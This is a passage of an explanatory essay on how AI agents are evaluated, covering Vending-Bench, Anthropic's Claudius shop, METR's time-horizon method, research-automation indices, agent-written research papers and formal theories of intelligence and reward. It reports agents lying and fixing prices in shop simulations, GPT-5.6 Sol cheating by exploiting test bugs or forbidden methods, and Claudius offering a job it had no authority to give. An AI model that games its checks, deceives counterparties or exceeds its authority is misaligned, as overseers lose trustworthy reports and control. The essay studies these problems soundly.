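It's unclear how much dishonesty helps overall. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest score of any model. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the arena with clean tactics. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of lying because the models differ in many other ways.

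People also disagree about whether the lies are misconduct. Earlier instructions told the agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. Some argue that this makes the simulation a game, and that an honest person may still bluff in the board game Diplomacy. Others argue that developers want models to have their own ethical standards, which the models should follow even when given such an instruction. Either way, the balance is a poor guide for a company choosing an agent to deal with real suppliers, because the company would be answerable for what the agent told them.

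Testers could treat honesty as a separate constraint, as the full definition does with safety, and disqualify any run in which the agent lied or fixed prices. They would then have to decide what else to prohibit, and a model might find a profitable trick they hadn't prohibited.

### Mistakes, experiments and the length of the test

Suppose agents A and B each run a small shop. A sells soft drinks and crisps and makes $200 every month. B spends its first month trying unusual products and loses $300. One of the products sells well, and from then on B makes $300 a month.

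| Total profit after | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $200 | −$300 |
| 6 months | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 12 months | $2,400 | $3,000 |

An owner who compares the agents after one month will replace B, while an owner who waits a year will prefer it. Both owners use the same measure, and neither agent has changed its strategy in response to the test.

B may simply have been lucky. If none of its unusual products had sold, it would have gone back to drinks and crisps at $200 a month and finished the year with −300 + 11 × 200 = $1,900. Let p be the chance, before the trial, that one of the products sells well. The trial is worth making if

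3,000p + 1,900(1 − p) > 2,400,

which means that p must be above about 45%. With a chance of 60%, the trial was a good decision, but B will still finish behind A 40% of the time. With a chance of 10%, it was a poor one that sometimes pays off. The final balance is the same for a sensible trial that succeeded and a foolish one that succeeded.

The length of the test changes which trials are worth running. Over two years, B makes $6,600 if the trial succeeds and $4,300 if it fails, compared with $4,800 for A. The trial is therefore worth running if p, the chance of success, is above about 22%. A trial with a 30% chance of success is a good idea for an agent that has two years, although it would be a mistake if the agent had only one.

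In a simulation, testers can repeat the year and average out some of the luck, as Andon Labs does. They can also examine more than the final balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines at different sites, says that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and describes newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. That helps explain a result, but someone still has to choose how long the test should last. A fixed end date also changes the best strategy. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent gains nothing from stock left over at the end of the year, so it should stop restocking shortly before then, while a shop that will reopen on 1 January should keep restocking.

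### Human managers are judged by profit too

One reply is that shop owners also judge human managers by profit, and this works well enough. A manager may look good after a lucky year, or raise this year's profit by neglecting the shop, but owners still find profit a useful measure of management.

A manager rarely answers for profit alone. Before anyone knows whether tungsten cubes will sell, a board can ask why she wants to stock them and decide how long to try selling them. Accounting rules let her spread the cost of an etching machine over the years she uses it. American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals to fix prices, however profitable. Custom matters too, because a supplier who discovers that a quote was false may refuse to deal with her again.

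Anthropic's staff had to provide much of this themselves. An employee asked Claudius for a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. A vote to name the supervising agent ended with Claudius announcing that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse the appointment.

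The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was meant to supply some of this control automatically. It set sales targets for Claudius, which needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Seymour, not because of it. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

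## AI agents on set tasks and on research questions they choose

Testers of software agents more often set many separate tasks, each with a fixed way of checking the result, than judge a year of decisions by one number, such as a shop's bank balance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses tasks like these to estimate how long a job can be before an agent fails at it half the time.

### METR's time horizon

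Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt the tasks first, and METR times the attempts that succeed. It averages them with the geometric mean, under which one hour and four hours average two hours, so one very slow attempt has less influence. For tasks that lack such timings, METR estimates how long a person would need. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

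chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, e is about 2.718, and β sets how steeply success falls each time t doubles. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6.

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
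| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

An employer who can accept only one failure in five would have to limit this agent to tasks of up to about 48 minutes. The 50% level is a convention, and few employers would consider it sufficient. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the agent may take more or less time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

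Anthropic found the same basic pattern outside METR's tasks. In ordinary use, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

METR's tasks are bounded in every respect, because METR chooses them, writes the checks on the agent's work and decides what the agent may use. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that these tasks therefore miss much of what researchers do. It gives the example of someone who coordinates five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion of success.

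### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

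| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's previous estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

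How testers score cheating can greatly affect the estimated time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β again at 0.6, the horizons are 6, 16 and 43 hours. The curve is fairly flat, so a moderate change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

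If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model does the task as instructed. This may understate what the model can do, since it might have finished the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the checker, which is of little use to a customer who wants working software. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

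METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. So METR had to fall back on judgement even for bounded tasks. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

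METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Rewriting the instructions might therefore change the horizon measured for the same model.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what the designer intended.

In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. People understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

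The designers had used points as a stand-in for winning, but points stopped tracking winning once a program searched hard for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law but not of dishonesty, because nobody had told the program to finish the race. Some of the attempts that METR calls cheating are different because the task explicitly prohibited the method. In those cases the instructions were adequate, but the checker failed to enforce them.

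Testers can fix a faulty checker, but they often don't notice the fault. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, reports that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. The value of a high score on a set task therefore depends on how well someone has examined the way the agent got it.

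### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also use agents for their own research, where each task has a real purpose and nobody has prepared a checker in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this OpenAI means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to reach the next level by March 2028, with an automated AI researcher that would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

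At the intern level, people still choose the questions, set the priorities, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into the six research phases that Epoch AI proposed: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in all six phases between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

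OpenAI used an AI agent to review its own agents' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended work, so the published rates mostly describe tasks whose results are easy to check.

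OpenAI's researchers now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure counts a day of agent work the same whether it leads to a discovery or goes to an experiment nobody needed.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in the same month. It uses Epoch AI's scale for how much of a task AI does.

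| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing a text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

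According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and the share Claude led was level 4, so at least 64% was at level 3. None was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a starting point of 1% in March.

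Level 4 begins with a request from a person, although the word "leads" suggests that Claude decides what to do. Mint explains that a level 5 system would identify a problem itself and determine what work it required. By Anthropic's account, then, Claude was not yet choosing its own research problems in any of the work the index covers.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Epoch AI calls its scale quite subjective. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a human directed the work, which a Slack conversation may not show. If staff wrote about their work differently, some of it could move from one level to the other.

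Both companies' figures are self-reported, which matters because an outside review found problems with earlier evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

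The share of work done by agents also becomes harder to interpret as automation spreads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's bottleneck has moved to people reviewing the code. If agents take over everything except choosing the direction of research, they may do nearly all of the work while its pace still depends on that choice.

Anthropic has also tested a small part of that choice. According to gentic.news, its best model was given records of research sessions and picked a better next step than the human researcher did in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researcher had already chosen the project, however, and the result depends on somebody's judgement of which step was better.

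### Two research questions and two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom and had people outside the AI companies judge the results. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

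One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of numbers is given data that differ from what it was built to handle. People chose both questions, but the agents had to choose the hypotheses, data and experiments, and decide what would count as an answer.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and open web access. It could start other agents to help and use several AI tools to review its drafts.

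The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the contribution small and the writing almost impossible to understand. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and did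 not change course in the 110 hours left before the original deadline.

That agent did, however, change its question after its detectors failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called drawing this conclusion from a few failed attempts "a huge leap". The agent may have had little choice but to write such a paper, because its instructions required one and gave it no way to report that it had none worth submitting, but it did have the time and money to try again.

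Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, meaning that the agents didn't hide or misrepresent results to make their papers look better. They usually began with an attractive claim and dropped it when the evidence went against it. The agent that wrote the data paper reported its experiments honestly but showed poor research judgement.

The agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the problems human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, but they can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have been right both times.

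Two papers are very little evidence, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this. They also repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding harness. Sol found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

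Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't show what the best agents can do now. It does fit the earlier view of AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Progress on the checkable parts of research has been fast. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

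### Ideas before and after somebody carries them out

Rating a research idea takes much less work than testing it, and early studies of AI-generated research ideas relied on ratings. Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these together with ideas from a language model, without knowing which ideas came from the model. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

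In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the result. New reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. On many measures the order reversed, and the experts' ideas scored higher.

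The reviewers in the first study saw only a plan, while those in the second could see whether the method worked, whether a simpler one would have done as well, and whether the experiment tested the claim. A plan can sound original because nobody has tried it, even though experienced researchers have avoided it for reasons the plan doesn't mention.

The second set of ratings, too, reflects more than the ideas, including the skill of the person who carried out each project. Even a good question can have a disappointing answer, and with only 43 projects, a few unlucky ones could affect the comparison. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the model's ideas went to weaker researchers.

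Reviewers can also mistake a borrowed idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi, in *All That Glitters is not Novel* (2025), asked 13 experts to look specifically for plagiarism in 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing methods or borrowed heavily from them. Reviewers who aren't looking for plagiarism would probably miss much of it, particularly when the source is obscure.

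Some developers have submitted their systems' papers to real conferences. Kirgis and colleagues describe how Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a major language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi after people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

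One acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, as with trading backtests. AI has made it cheap to produce many papers, and if each has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one acceptance.

### Art students without an assignment

Psychologists studied how people choose problems long before anyone could study how machines do. In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi of the University of Chicago observed 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. They put 27 objects on a table and asked each student to choose some, arrange them on a second table and draw them. Nobody told the students what the drawing should be about or what would make it good.

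To study how each student found something to draw, the psychologists recorded how many objects the student handled, how closely the student examined them, and how unusual the chosen ones were. While the student drew, they watched for signs that the problem was still open, such as the student rearranging the objects or changing the composition late. They called this behaviour problem finding, as distinct from solving a problem that somebody else has set.

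Five established artists and critics, who didn't know how the students had worked, rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value. Students who explored more before they began tended to make drawings that the judges rated more original. The link with craftsmanship was weaker, which makes sense if craftsmanship depends mainly on carrying out an idea.

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi reported the study in *The Creative Vision* (1976), along with a follow-up about seven years after the experiment. Many of the former students had given up fine art. Across the whole group, those who had scored higher on problem finding tended to be more successful as artists, judged by measures such as exhibitions and gallery representation. The correlation was only about 0.3, so problem finding accounted for about 9% of the variance in success.

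The study comes closer than most to measuring the choice of a problem, but it measures the behaviour that leads up to the choice. It does not score whether drawing a leather-bound book was a better decision than drawing a bunch of grapes. The behaviour would also be a poor target for an AI agent, because a developer could easily train an agent to consider more options and delay its decision, and the agent might still choose no better. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar when they told their agents to spend a minimum time exploring, and the agents soon stopped following the instruction.

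In the follow-up, recognition from galleries and critics is an imperfect measure of how good an artist is, because their attention helps to make a career. An artist also needs money, contacts and persistence. With 31 people, the correlation is also very uncertain.

### How much reviewers disagree

Scientists usually leave the judgement to peer review, in which other researchers decide whether a question was worth asking and whether the paper answers it. To measure how consistent these decisions are, the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of those the first accepted.

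Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree on 25%. Half of the disagreements are papers the first committee accepts and the second rejects. These make up 12.5% of all papers, or half of those the first committee accepts. If each committee picked 25% of papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The reviewers did better than chance, but their disagreement rate was closer to chance than to zero.

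In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers in the seven years since. The reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations for the accepted papers, but they did for the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

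Citations are a doubtful measure of quality because fashionable topics attract more of them. But they reflect what other researchers found useful, which a committee has to guess in advance.

### Using judgements as a performance measure

More reviewers can reduce the disagreement. The NeurIPS experiments attributed about half of the variation in review scores to the reviewer's own taste. If the tastes of different reviewers are independent, averaging k reviews divides that half by k, so the share of the variation that reflects the paper becomes

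(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2k)) = k/(k + 1).

One review gives 50%, three give 75% and nine give 90%. A funder or an AI company could therefore get a fairly stable score for an agent's research by paying for enough reviews, then set a sufficient threshold on that score, as with any other performance measure.

An average score can be stable and still wrong, because averaging removes the differences between reviewers but leaves any errors they share. The reviewers who preferred the language model's ideas in 2024 were probably making similar mistakes, and another 100 reviewers might well have preferred the same ideas. The only remedy in these studies was to carry out the ideas, and carrying out 43 of them took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work.

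Expert judgement is therefore most useful for checking whether a paper meets a minimum standard. Reviewers who know a subject can tell when a paper's data are badly chosen or its claims go beyond its evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers were confident about both rejections. An agent whose papers often failed this check would clearly not be ready to run research by itself. Ranking two agents that both pass is much harder, especially if they chose different questions. One may have answered a modest question thoroughly while the other made a little progress on an important one, and reviewers have no common unit for comparing them.

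Training agents on the measure could also make it less reliable. An agent rewarded for reviewers' approval could learn to choose questions that reviewers find exciting, or to write in a way that hides weak results. Human reviewers might notice this in a few papers, but not if they had thousands to read, and an AI reviewer trained on their past decisions would learn the same preferences.

Later results are harder to fake, because other researchers have to build on the work and find that it holds up, but these results take years to arrive. A seven-year follow-up like the one with the art students would assess an AI model long after its developer had replaced it.

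## Universal intelligence as a score across all environments

Every score so far depends on someone's choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, tried to remove that choice by scoring an agent on every task a computer could present. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", based on what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common, and took "a wide range" to mean every environment that a program can generate.

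### The formula

An environment can be as small as noughts and crosses or as large as a simulated city. It sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards because this works even for an agent that doesn't understand language, much as a trainer can teach a dog a trick with treats. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

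where the sum runs over all computable environments.

- π is the agent and μ is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. The formula admits only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ on a reference machine. This is an idealised computer that can run any program, and whoever applies the formula has to choose one.
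- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Nobody would count 58 as correct, because the rule behind it is much more complicated.

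Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat random play in almost every environment.

This ranking is of little use to someone who needs a particular job done. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by the agent with the highest universal score, because that agent starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's car would drive far better, although it would do worse at nearly everything else.

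Like Chollet's formula, the score depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program will eventually produce that output or run for ever. Legg and Hutter suggest using a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time.

### How the reference machine can change the ranking

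Suppose there are only two environments, with K of 3 and 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are

A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116

B: 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.091.

Now suppose someone uses another reference machine, on which the first environment takes five bits and the second takes three.

| | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | A's score | B's score |
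|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.128 |

B now has three times A's score, although neither agent has changed. The ranking of the two warehouse robots likewise depended on how much of the packaging was new.

A program's length depends on the machine because some machines make certain things easier to describe. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a chess environment might take only a few bits. A theorem limits this effect. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But in the toy example, a two-bit change reversed the ranking, and real translators can be much longer than two bits.

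*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, to show how severe this problem can be. AIXI weights all computable environments as the formula does and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it has the highest possible universal score if the tester and AIXI use the same reference machine.

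If the tester uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to zero. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is an environment that gives no further reward after that action and the full reward after any other. If the tester chooses a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it gets nearly the highest score.

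A bad choice of reference machine can do lasting damage to AIXI itself. Suppose the machine gives a very high weight to the possibility that departing from some routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI will follow the routine as long as the rewards are reasonably high, so it never discovers that the penalty isn't real. A program that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem because it sees the right answer each time and corrects itself, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

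Leike and Hutter conclude that the universal score is "entirely subjective". They agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and two sensible machines might well rank most real agents similarly. Legg and Hutter had expected this for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But "sensible" is hard to define. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it wouldn't exclude much. A bad machine that makes AIXI follow a routine until its expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the good one. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the routine, but a routine such as "do nothing" is very short.

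### Who supplies the reward

The universal score covers an enormous range of tasks, but the agent doesn't choose any of them. Each environment comes with its own reward, and the agent's only goal is to collect it. Legg and Hutter decided against making reward part of the agent because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time. They thought the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that evaluates what happens. For simplicity, they put the goal system inside the environment.

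This score leaves out what was hardest to score in the research cases, which was choosing the right question to work on. If an environment rewards correct answers to one question, an agent gets nothing for dropping that question in favour of a more important one. An environment can reward good questions only if someone has already written a program that recognises them.

One reply is that choosing tasks is itself a task that serves a higher objective. A shop agent that decides to stock tungsten cubes is choosing a task to make a profit, and a research agent might choose questions to advance medicine. If this is correct, a tester needs only the right top-level measure and can treat everything below it as planning.

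### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), proposed a general version of this argument in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* that pursuing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study under the name of intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to recognise dirty plates, plan its work and perhaps ask people when they have finished eating.

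If they are right, a good enough agent with a fixed reward would also learn to choose useful tasks, because this would bring it more reward. This remains a hypothesis. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation can't explain knowledge, language, imitation or several other activities. Even if reward is enough to produce these abilities, someone still has to choose the reward.

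Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent them if and only if they meet five conditions:

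1. Completeness: of any two histories, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
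5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step.

If all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the factor in the fifth condition. The first four conditions are the classic ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in economics. By themselves they guarantee a value for each whole history, but calculating the reward for a step may then require remembering everything that came before.

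### Goals that a simple reward can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action (and sometimes on the situation that follows). Their result covers three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable ways to behave, as a ranking of ways to behave, or as a ranking of sequences of events. Each kind includes some tasks that have no Markov reward.

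In a small example of the same kind, a robot goes back and forth between two shelves and stocks each with tea or coffee. The shop's owner wants one shelf of each and doesn't mind which shelf holds which. The reward depends only on the shelf in front of the robot and on what the robot puts there. Let t₁ and c₁ be the rewards for tea and coffee on the first shelf, and t₂ and c₂ those for the second.

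| First shelf | Second shelf | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | t₁ + c₂ | Yes |
| Coffee | Tea | c₁ + t₂ | Yes |
| Tea | Tea | t₁ + t₂ | No |
| Coffee | Coffee | c₁ + c₂ | No |

The two acceptable rows together total t₁ + t₂ + c₁ + c₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable rows can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner chooses. Her preferences break the fifth condition because whether tea is better on the second shelf depends on what is on the first.

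This problem is easy to solve by letting the robot's situation include what it last put on the other shelf. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method for checking whether a task in a given environment has a Markov reward and, if so, finding one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples, not general conditions for telling which tasks will fail.

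Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose an investor gets $0 or $1 by chance and then chooses whether to take another dollar. If she dislikes variation enough, she takes it only if she first got $0, so she always ends up with $1. Her best choice depends on what happened earlier, and again the solution is to keep track of it.

Hard limits are more difficult to express as a reward, and the full definition of a bounded task contains one. Suppose a manager wants a robot to move as many items as possible while keeping the chance of an injury on a shift below 1%. Plan A moves 250 items an hour with no risk. Plan B moves 300 with a 1.5% risk, so the manager chooses A. Now suppose she tosses a coin before the shift and leaves the robot switched off if the coin lands heads. Plan A now moves 125 items an hour on average. Plan B moves 150 with a 0.75% risk, which is within the limit, so she prefers B.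 This breaks the independence condition, so no single reward can represent her preferences, even one that depends on the whole history. Subtracting a penalty for each injury wouldn't preserve the limit, because a fast enough robot could make up for the penalty by moving more items.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. A defender of the hypothesis could call the manager's preferences unreasonable, since a coin toss shouldn't make a dangerous plan acceptable. That is a fair criticism of how she worded the limit, but regulators and engineers do write limits on average risk, so the hypothesis doesn't cover all the goals people set.

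### Does a higher objective solve the problem?

The higher-objective argument works for the shop agents because their owners chose a measure, the bank balance, before the agents started. Every choice of product was a means of increasing that balance.

It is weaker for research. The theorem turns preferences into a reward, but only if somebody already has them. Completeness requires a funder to compare every pair of possible results, including answers to different questions. Conference reviewers couldn't consistently judge even the papers they were given.

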